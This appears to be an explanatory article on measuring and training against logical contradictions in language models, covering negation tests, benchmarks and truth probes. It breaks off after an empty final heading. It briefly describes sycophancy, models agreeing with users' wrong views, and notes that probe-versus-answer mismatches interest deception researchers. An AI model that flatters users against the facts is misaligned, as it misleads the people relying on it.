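# Logical consistency in neural networks: measuring contradictions and training against them

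## What does it mean for a neural network to contradict itself?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in and produce text, and many people now use them as sources of fact. Such a model contradicts itself when its claims, or the degrees of belief that researchers attribute to it, cannot all be correct. Researchers study how often this happens, how to measure it, and whether training can make it rarer.

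In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked Meta's 2023 language model Llama-2 70B "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?", and it answered "true" to both. It also accepted that an albatross is a virus, although no animal is a virus. A reader who has never heard of albatrosses can still tell that one of the first two answers is wrong, because a contradiction reveals an error even to someone who doesn't know the correct answer.

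Some models newer than Llama-2 do much better. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its opposite were almost perfectly consistent. But in their own tests, Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model that anyone can download, rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs by one method of measurement. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model had that item wrong.

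### From question to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small ordinary network processes each token's vector separately. Each operation adds its result to the token's existing vector. Researchers call the vector that accumulates these results across layers the residual stream. Activations, or internal representations, are all the numbers the network computes between input and output.

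The model uses the last vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the model picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the process.

Researchers can also look at the activations directly. They train a probe, a small classifier separate from the model, to predict some property from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to trying to infer from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

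### Where the conflict can lie

A model can contradict itself within one response, for example by dating a battle to 1415 at the start of an essay and to 1420 at the end. Anyone who reads the whole text closely can catch such contradictions. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) is about contradictions in generated text.

The contradiction between the albatross answers is harder to notice, because they come from separate questions and each looks unremarkable by itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many language model failures become apparent only when someone compares responses to related inputs. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. Each sycophantic reply may read well, and the problem is visible only when it is set beside the reply to a user with the opposite opinion.

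A network's activations can also conflict with its answer. A probe may read "false" from the activations while the model writes "true". This mismatch interests people who want to detect deception, but a faulty probe would produce the same mismatch.

Finally, the beliefs that a probe reads from activations can contradict each other. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts and tested them on sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports better results for probes on statements combined with "and" or "or", with higher accuracy in more capable models.

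### What licenses the word "belief"

Calanzone and colleagues ask the model, for example, "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability that the next token is affirmative ("yes", "true" and so on) as its degree of belief that the statement is true. If the most likely token is neither affirmative nor negative, they record the belief as undetermined. Other researchers ask the model to state a probability, or sample many answers and count how often the same one recurs.

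These methods can give different results for the same model. The 196 double rejections of Qwen3.8-27B, roughly 40% of the 480 pairs, come from next-token probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked the model to state its probabilities in writing, it put a statement and its negation both above one half or both below it in only 57 pairs, or 12%.

As Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a broken rule means that the model's beliefs conflict, that the measurement misreports them, or both. To tell these apart, they check whether the measurement gives the same value when only the wording changes. If it does and the rule is still broken, they attribute the violation to the beliefs. Their headline result does not quite pass this test. In 31% of cases, a Qwen reasoning model was more confident about a two-step question than about its second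 step alone with the first answer supplied, and they attribute this to the model. But their measure of confidence, agreement among sampled answers, also shifted by 0.163 on average between paraphrases, so some of the 31% may come from the measurement.

There is an older objection, that a language model only predicts the next token and so cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a system with the means by which it reaches the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they track the truth about many things all the same. Whether a model does so is then an empirical matter, and they propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each by degree, before anyone calls it belief-like:

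- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly true on matters where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: the readings obey logic or the probability rules, survive rewording, and extend to combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the representation when it produces its output.

Coherence alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, because the property "most Westerners believe this sentence" could pass many coherence checks without reflecting what the model itself believes.

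Much of the research on models' answers can use a looser standard for what counts as a belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses the term in a "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)" sense, as a convenient way to describe behavior, and tests whether the supposed beliefs are consistent across paraphrases and logically related statements. In this sense, a belief is a number that a stated method assigns to a statement for a given model.

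### The rules as constraints on probabilities

Let P(A) be the probability that a model gives to statement A. Three rules do most of the work:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Implication: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- Conjunction: P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

All three rules follow from assigning a weight to each way the world could be, with the weights summing to 1. P(A) is the total weight of the worlds in which A is true. Exactly one of A and its negation is true in each world, so their probabilities sum to 1, which is the negation rule. If A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so P(B) is at least P(A). The worlds where A and B are both true are included in the worlds where A is true and in the worlds where B is true, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A) or P(B).

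The following table shows three invented sets of probabilities about albatrosses.

| Statement | Contradictory | Consistent | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: it is a bird | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| not A: it is not a bird | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| B: it is an animal | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| C: it can fly | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A and C: it is a bird and can fly | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

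The contradictory column breaks every rule. The probabilities of A and its negation sum to 1.20 instead of 1. Being a bird implies being an animal, but "bird" gets 0.90 and "animal" only 0.80. The combined statement gets 0.70, which is more than the 0.60 given to one of its parts.

A bettor who relies on such numbers can lose money. Suppose someone pays 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if the albatross is a bird, and 0.30 for a ticket worth 1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 0.20 either way. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) builds a test for language models on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which gives the exact condition for a set of stated probabilities to fit a single probability measure. The test's score is zero when they fit and positive when they do not, and its size shows how far someone could exploit them.

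Two more rules, symmetry and transitivity, concern relations. A symmetric relation must get the same answer in both directions: if Ann is married to Bob, Bob is married to Ann. *Taxonomy-based CheckList for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) writes this as f(x, y) = f(y, x). The symmetry rule does not apply to relations such as "is taller than". Transitivity means that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and the probabilities must satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C). The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example of a violation by Macaw, a question-answering model. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but answered no when asked whether a magpie has wings.

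Some of these rules follow from the meaning of "not" or "and" alone, while others depend on facts about the world. Calanzone and colleagues use the rule that an albatross can fly if it is a bird, which is true of albatrosses but would be false of penguins. Violating a rule is therefore a contradiction only if the rule is sound. The same paper also describes a failure of "reverse implication", in which Llama-2 70B rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" and accepted "an albatross is not an organism". But an implication with a false premise is satisfied whatever its conclusion, so those two answers break no rule. The second answer instead contradicts the model's other answer, that an albatross is an organism, so this is another failure of negation.

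### Invariance, logical consistency and truth

Much of the literature uses "consistency" to mean invariance, which is simpler than logical consistency. A model is invariant if it gives the same answer, or has the same activations, when the input changes in a way that should not matter. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) begins from the familiar complaint that a model's response changes when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Adding a remark about what the user thinks is another change that should not matter.

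Logical consistency links different statements and often requires different answers to them. A "yes" to "Is an albatross an organism?" requires a "no" to the negated question. Pres and colleagues write invariance as f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is a change to the input x and f(x) is the model's output. They write logical consistency as f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is a matching change to the output. For negation, g inserts the word "not" and g′ turns a probability p into 1 − p.

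A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly stable under rewording but contradicts itself on every pair of a statement and its negation. Conversely, a model could give a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one wording, and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. Each pair sums to 1, but the probabilities change with the wording. Strictly speaking, this also breaks a logical rule, since paraphrases imply each other and must get equal probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore count stability under rewording as part of coherence, whereas Matta and colleagues keep it separate because they use it to judge whether to trust the measurement.

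Neither property guarantees that the answers are true. The five answers in the last column of the table describe an albatross as a flightless non-animal. All five are wrong, but they obey every rule, so checking their consistency would not reveal the errors. Consistency checks can catch some other sets of errors. A model that reversed all the facts would accept "an albatross is a fish" and deny "an albatross is an animal", which breaks the implication rule. The negation rule alone would not catch the reversal, because swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the sum at 1.

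True statements never contradict each other, so every contradiction contains at least one error. Good average performance does not guarantee consistency. Matta and colleagues consider a model that is right, say, 70% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.7 in every answer. Its confidence matches its success rate, so it is calibrated. But it would also give 0.7 to each of two mutually exclusive answers, even though their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

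### Training against contradictions

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The gradient gives, for each adjustable number in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. A training step moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pre-training repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set chosen for a purpose, such as answers that people rated highly.

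An ordinary loss scores each input on its own, and nothing in it connects the two albatross questions. Pres and colleagues see this as the reason why contradictions survive so much training. They concede that consistency could emerge anyway, given an expressive enough model and wide enough data, and the result for GPT-5 suggests that on simple negation it sometimes has. Their remedy is to add a term that looks at several outputs together:

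total loss = task loss + λ × consistency penalty

The penalty grows as the model's outputs or activations violate a stated relation, and its weight λ sets how much it counts relative to the task loss. One simple penalty for negation is the square of P(A) + P(not A) − 1. With 0.9 and 0.3 from the table, it equals 0.04, and its gradient pushes both probabilities down with a strength of 0.4. If A is the correct answer, the task loss pushes P(A) up with a strength of about 1.1. At λ = 1, P(A) therefore rises while P(not A) falls, and the contradiction shrinks because the wrong probability is corrected. Once λ exceeds about 2.8, the penalty pushes P(A) down too, so the model becomes less sure of something true. Without a task loss, a model could satisfy the penalty by answering 0.5 to everything. More general penalties handle any logical formula. The best known is semantic loss, the negative logarithm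 of the probability that the model's predictions satisfy the formula.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a definition that covers a wide family of methods. Each one minimizes the average of

d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

over inputs x and pairs of variations τ₁ and τ₂. Choosing a method means choosing the source of variation τ, the thing f that must agree, and the measure of disagreement d. The variation might be a second random sample, another answer format, or a clean and a wrapped prompt, meaning a plain request and the same request with a cue added that should not change the response. What must agree might be the final answer, or the residual stream, in which case d can be the distance between two sets of activations. A logical rule fits the same template if f first converts the outputs to a common scale, so that the answer to a negated question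 enters as 1 − p. The formula contains no correct answer. Researchers can therefore apply it to questions that nobody has labeled, and it gives a model no reason to abandon an error that it repeats under every variation.

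## How are contradictions in a model's answers measured?

A basic test changes a question in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. A tester might ask a model "Is an albatross a bird?" and "Is an albatross not a bird?" in separate conversations, so that it can't repeat its earlier answer for the sake of consistency. Inserting "not" should reverse the answer, so answering "yes" to both questions breaks the rule. The contradiction rate is the share of tested pairs, or larger groups, of answers that break the rule.

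In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on open questions. They took questions about facts, logical puzzles and images from six existing benchmarks and wrote four negated versions of each, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They then measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to a negated version, such as "Madrid" for both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The rates for six open models ranged from 37% to 71%.

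These rates cover only part of the data, because GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 52% of the original questions correctly. They also vary widely between tests. The same model repeated its answer in 39% of cases on one set of questions about images and in 68% on one set of reasoning problems, so a model's contradiction rate means little unless the test is named. In the open models, repetition became more frequent as confidence in the original answer rose. This is odd, because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital has a strong reason not to name it when asked for a city that is not the capital.

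### Rules that apply only sometimes

The negation rule applies to every pair of answers, but an implication constrains a model only if it accepts the premise. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, dealt with this by defining two rates:

- Global violation: the examples that break a rule, divided by all examples.
- Conditional violation: the examples that break a rule, divided by the examples in which the rule's condition holds.

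Suppose three models each answer 1,000 pairs of questions of the form "Is it a bird?" and "Is it an animal?". The numbers are invented.

| Model | Accepts "bird" | Accepts "bird" but rejects "animal" | Global violation | Conditional violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50 | 5% | 10% |
| B | 50 | 25 | 2.5% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

Model B is twice as good as model A by the global rate, but it contradicts itself in half the cases where the rule applies. Model C never accepts a premise, so it never violates an implication, and its perfect global score is not evidence about its logic.

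The global and conditional violation rates also differed widely in real networks. Li, Gupta and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a network labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. They tested this symmetry rule on 100,000 pairs with BERT, a 2018 language network that they had fine-tuned for the task. BERT broke the rule, labeling only one order of the sentences a contradiction, in 18.1% of all pairs (the global rate) and in 59.6% of the pairs where it labeled at least one order a contradiction (the conditional rate), so the latter group made up about 30% of all pairs.

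In one of their experiments, the two rates moved in opposite directions. With only 5% of the training data, a second round of fine-tuning lowered the global rate from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised the conditional rate from 62.4% to 67.1%. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate again shows that the share of pairs in which the network predicted a contradiction fell from about 41% to about 33%. The global rate fell because the rule applied to fewer pairs.

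The global rate is still useful because it measures how many bad predictions a user of that dataset would encounter. The conditional rate also misses some contradictions. A model that answers "yes" to everything accepts every conclusion along with every premise, so it scores zero on both rates even though it fails every negation test.

### Which logical operations cause the trouble

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark, CRTBench, that separates logical operations from mere rewording. It has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations, for 1,750 questions in all. A typical base question states that if it is raining the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The reformulations come from six operations:

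- Contraposition turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".
- Double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- De Morgan's laws turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B".
- Quantifier rewriting exchanges equivalent statements about "all", "some" or "none", such as "every dog barks" and "no dog fails to bark".
- Negation flipping asks "Is the ground not wet?", which should normally reverse a yes or no.
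- Passive voice asks "Is the ground made wet?". It changes the wording and keeps the logic, so it serves as the control.

Double negation and negation flipping apply to all 350 question families, contraposition to 290 and the passive to 300, but De Morgan's laws apply to only 50 and quantifier rewriting to 60. Gu and Chen checked the correct answers by hand, because automatically reversing the original answer would sometimes be wrong. For example, if we know only that an animal is a mammal, the answer to both "Is it necessarily a dog?" and "Can we rule out that it is a dog?" is no.

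The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Base accuracy is the share of base questions a model gets right, and family consistency is the share of families in which it gets all five versions right. The other columns give the share of families in which it gets both the base question and the named reformulation right. "High reasoning" means the tester set the model to reason for longer before answering. All figures are percentages from April 2026.

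| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contraposition | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
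| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Only a little of the gap for GPT-5.4-mini arises because a family has five chances to fail instead of one. If the model got each version right 98.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right in about 95% of families, but it did so in only 60.3%. Converting the percentages for all six operations back into counts gives roughly 163 failures, about 80 of them on contraposition and about 54 on double negation. Asking the model to think step by step raised its family consistency only to 61.7%.

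Gu and Chen conclude that logical operations, not surface wording, cause the inconsistency. The passive-voice control supports this for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 98.7% on the passive and 72.4% on contraposition, but not for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about as low on the passive (94.0%) as on double negation (93.1%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the passive than on either contraposition or double negation. Those two models' failures could come largely from sensitivity to wording.

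Extra reasoning changed which types of question GPT-5.4 failed, but not its overall score. Its family consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifier questions. The model had become too cautious, answering "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions when all 119 had a definite answer.

A family can count as inconsistent even if the model never contradicts itself, so family consistency is not quite the reverse of a contradiction rate. This happens when a model wrongly answers "Cannot be determined" to all five versions. It can have happened in at most five of the 40 failed families here, because Gu and Chen's breakdown by operation leaves only five wrong abstentions for contraposition. In the other 35 or more, GPT-5.4 contradicted itself by giving a definite answer to one version of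 a question and calling an equivalent version undecidable.

### Contradictions within one response

A program can easily compare two one-word answers, but in a long response a judge must first find passages that seem to conflict and then decide whether they do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give unusually exact instructions for this. Their benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 questions about images. They ran 25 models on it in two modes, reasoning before answering and answering directly. Another language model, Seed-2.0-Pro, then judged each final response.

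To record a "hard contradiction", the judge must find two specific passages that meet all of these conditions:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They assume the same conditions, time and way of measuring.
- They cannot both be true.
- The response neither withdraws one of them nor offers it as a mere alternative.
- Both still stand as claims in the answer.

The instructions describe four forms of contradiction. A response may give two conflicting final answers, or assign incompatible properties to one object. It may give two values for one quantity, such as saying there are six circles and then counting three on the left and four on the right. It may also derive one result and state another, such as finding that x = 3, checking it, and then concluding that x = 5. Corrected statements, hedges such as "possibly", differences between two stated assumptions, and answers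 that are merely wrong do not count.

By this standard, contradictions are rare in the strongest models. The judge found them in 0.75% of GPT-5.5's direct responses and 0.14% of those it gave after reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8's rates were 1.18% and 0.44%, while those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, were 27% and 34%. Wang and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke failures, so ordinary use should produce fewer contradictions. But one of their rules lowers the count. If a response visibly wavers ("no, let me look again"), the judge records leaked reasoning and does not count the same text as a contradiction. This rule may partly explain why Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself in only 0.54% of its direct responses, since it leaked reasoning in 47% of them.

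The bigger weakness is the judge. Wang and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human labels on 2,500 other responses, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) and recall (the share of real cases that were flagged). F1 was between 90% and 95% for leaked reasoning, but only between 56% and 62.5% for contradictions, with Seed-2.0-Pro at the top. Its precision was about 54%, so humans rejected nearly half of the contradictions it reported. The researchers had deliberately filled that set with faulty responses, and where real contradictions are rarer, false alarms probably make up a larger share of the reports. GPT-5.5's 0.14% is about three responses out of 2,415. I would trust the contrast between the smallest and largest models, but not the ranking of the best ones.

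Judges can be checked against human labels or planted contradictions. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations in which the assistant subtly contradicts a correct statement from an earlier turn, for example by turning a "primary factor" into "one of several factors". Since the tester knows where the flaw is, a judge that misses it has failed. These contradictions are weaker than the hard contradictions of Wang and colleagues, who might not count the "primary factor" example because a primary factor can also be one of several.

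### Writing the rules down as formulas

CRTBench and PatternEval each have their own scoring rules. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework called ModelLog. The researcher writes the rules as logical formulas, then computes the probability that the model's predictions satisfy them.

The basic propositions concern single words. One might be that "dog" is an acceptable continuation of "A golden retriever is a", and another that it is an acceptable continuation of "A golden retriever is not a". The negation rule requires exactly one of them to be true. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the program treats them as independent and adds the probabilities of the two combinations that satisfy the rule, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

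That number needs a correction, because some formulas are easy to satisfy by luck. Two propositions have four combinations of true and false. Three of the four satisfy an implication, but only two satisfy the negation rule. If p is the computed probability and p₀ is the share of combinations that satisfy the formula, the corrected score is

score = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

A score of zero means the model does no better than chance, and a score of one means it certainly satisfies the rule. The example above scores (0.66 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.32. A pass-or-fail version counts every score above zero as consistent.

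Richardson and colleagues also raise each probability according to how many plausible continuations there are. After "A computer is not an", for example, the word "airplane" is acceptable, but a small model gave it a probability of only 0.0055 because dozens of other words would also fit.

This measure differs from the probability rules for degrees of belief. A model can pass with 0.9 and 0.3, which break the negation rule, and score zero with 0.5 and 0.5, which obey it. The score rewards a model for being decisive as well as consistent. This stops a model from doing well by keeping its probabilities near 0.5, but it also penalizes a model that is uncertain for good reason.

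Richardson and colleagues tested 12 pre-trained models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning. The models beat chance on only 16% to 23% of the negation examples and on 9% to 32% of the examples testing the rule that one place cannot be in two countries. Larger models did worse on implications. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the pass rate fell from 80% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest.

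Scores declined because the larger models gave a higher probability to the specific word ("dog") than to the general one ("mammal"), although every dog is a mammal. But people write "a golden retriever is a dog" far more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal", so a model could score worse here just by predicting human writing better. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. A next-word probability reflects how natural a sentence is as well as whether it is true, and their adjustment for the number of alternatives does not seem to separate the two.

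### What can distort the count

Many models tend to give the same answer to yes-or-no questions, whatever is asked. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One question states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether it is true that he might be there. They computed each model's accuracy separately for questions where the answer is yes and questions where it is no, and called the lower figure the competence floor. A model that always answers yes has a floor of zero, whatever the share of yes questions, because it gets every no question wrong. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above chance. Any test of yes-or-no consistency should include both kinds of question and report accuracy on each separately.

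Open-ended questions have this problem too. Yoon and colleagues found that models favor certain answers to negated questions, and that a model was especially likely to repeat its answer to the original question when that was also the answer it favored for negated ones.

Negated questions can also be ambiguous. "Is it not correct that he might be there?" can sound like an invitation to agree, whereas "Is it incorrect that he might be there?" cannot. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between such equivalent wordings. This casts some doubt on the albatross example, because a person who hears "Is an albatross not an organism?" might well say "true" and mean that it is one, and Llama-2 may have taken the question the same way. CRTBench's "Is the ground not wet?" has the same flaw. To address this, researchers can negate each question in several ways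 and see whether the violations persist. Yoon and colleagues did this with their four forms, and also checked that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous.

A fixed prompt format can hide inconsistencies as well as create them. Hasan and colleagues point out that an experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities were coherent used only one prompt format. The models they tested changed their yes-or-no judgments when the form of the question changed. They did not test GPT-5, so the results don't conflict, but coherence in one format is weak evidence of coherence in others.

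When a model hedges instead of committing to an answer, the tester must either count the abstention as a failure or discard it, and this choice can decide the result. All of GPT-5.4's errors on the quantifier questions at high reasoning were abstentions. Counting them as failures gives a family consistency of 20%, while discarding them leaves 131 answers, all correct, with no contradictions. Testers should therefore report how often the model abstained alongside how often it contradicted itself when it did commit, just as they should report the number of cases behind a conditional violation rate.

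Chance also produces contradictions, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. If a model answers every question correctly 95% of the time, with errors occurring at random, it will give incompatible answers to a question and its negation in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs, even if it handles negation perfectly. A tester can measure this background rate by asking the identical question several times, then compare it with the rate of disagreement between the question and its negation.

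Gu and Chen instead set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it (o4-mini did not), so that each model always picks its most probable next word. This removes most of the randomness, but a model that gives "yes" a 51% probability then answers the same way as one that gives it 100%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which tests whether open models detect contradictions in the text they receive, lists repeated sampling at temperatures above zero as future work.

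Restricting the allowed answers avoids most of the problems with automatic judges. CRTBench needs only a short program that looks for "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". The program failed to find an answer in only five responses, all from Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, such a test cannot detect a contradiction between two paragraphs of an essay.

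## How can consistency be measured inside the network?

The tests described so far use only a model's written answers, which depend on the form of the question, the permitted replies and chance as well as on what the model has learned. Researchers can also look for contradictions in the model's activations. One method uses the activations to estimate a probability for each of several related statements, then checks whether those probabilities follow the rules of logic. Another measures the distance between the activations for two equivalent prompts. A third reads a provisional answer from every layer and checks whether the answers match.

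### Reading probabilities from activations

To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model hundreds or thousands of statements already known to be true or false, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia". The researcher records the residual stream at each statement's last token in one layer, since only that position can contain information from the whole statement.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score z = w · h. It then converts the score to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z), so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive score becomes close to 1. The weights form a vector w, called the truth direction. The further a statement's activations lie along this direction, the higher the probability.

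After training, the researcher leaves the probe unchanged and applies it to logically related statements. Suppose it gives these invented probabilities:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.80 |
| not A | 0.35 |
| B | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.60 |

The probabilities of A and its negation should sum to 1, so the negation gap is |0.80 + 0.35 − 1| = 0.15. The probability of "A and B" should be at most 0.50, the smaller of its two parts, so the conjunction violation is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. It should also be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.30, which it is. For comparison, Li and colleagues measured a negation gap of 0.293 in the next-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B and 0.122 in the probabilities it wrote out.

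Some ways of using a probe hide the negation gap. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) combine the probe's readings for a statement and its negation into a single probability, ½(1 + p(A) − p(not A)). In the example, this gives 0.725 for A and 0.275 for its negation. Because the combined values always sum to 1, measuring contradictions requires the raw readings.

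### Probes on negated statements

Herrmann and Levinstein blamed the probing methods when probes failed on sentences containing "not", but Bao, Zhang and colleagues suspected the models themselves in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They tested four Llama-2 and four Llama-3.1 models from Meta, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Their statements cover six topics: animal classes, city locations, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries, and English translations of Spanish words. For each topic they trained probes on affirmative statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on the negations of those statements. They used four types of probe:

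- Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.
- A mass-mean probe subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones, and uses the difference as the truth direction.
- A linear support vector machine finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between true and false statements.
- A multi-layer perceptron is a small neural network, so its boundary can be curved.

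For each model, they chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the 70-billion-parameter models.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

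Bao and colleagues counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

Success rose with general ability, as measured by standard benchmarks. Mistral-7B, a model from another company, fitted this pattern, with success on about four topics. But an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success, so the table shows where probes beat chance on negations, not how reliably. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.6 has a perfect AUROC, yet its probabilities for a statement and its negation always sum to 1.5. Researchers also need to calculate the negation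 gap to find such contradictions.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. This can happen if a direction records only whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

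To trace the change, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions in the activations. One separates true from false in affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones, while the other works for both. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Bao and colleagues had placed their probes for the basic Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so some of that model's failures may come from reading the activations before the network had finished processing the negation.

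### Probes on "and" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four types of probe beat chance on every topic for both connectives. They did noticeably better with "and" than with "or" on animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words. As with negation, scores were higher in more capable models.

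These results are weaker evidence of logic than they look, because a network could get a perfect AUROC on conjunctions and on disjunctions while ignoring the connective. If it only added up how true the two parts are, two true parts would score 2, one true part 1, and two false parts 0. True conjunctions would then all score 2, above every false conjunction, and false disjunctions would all score 0, below every true disjunction. A better test would compare the probabilities for "A and B" and "A or B" when exactly one part is true, since only the second statement is then true.

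### What a failed test shows

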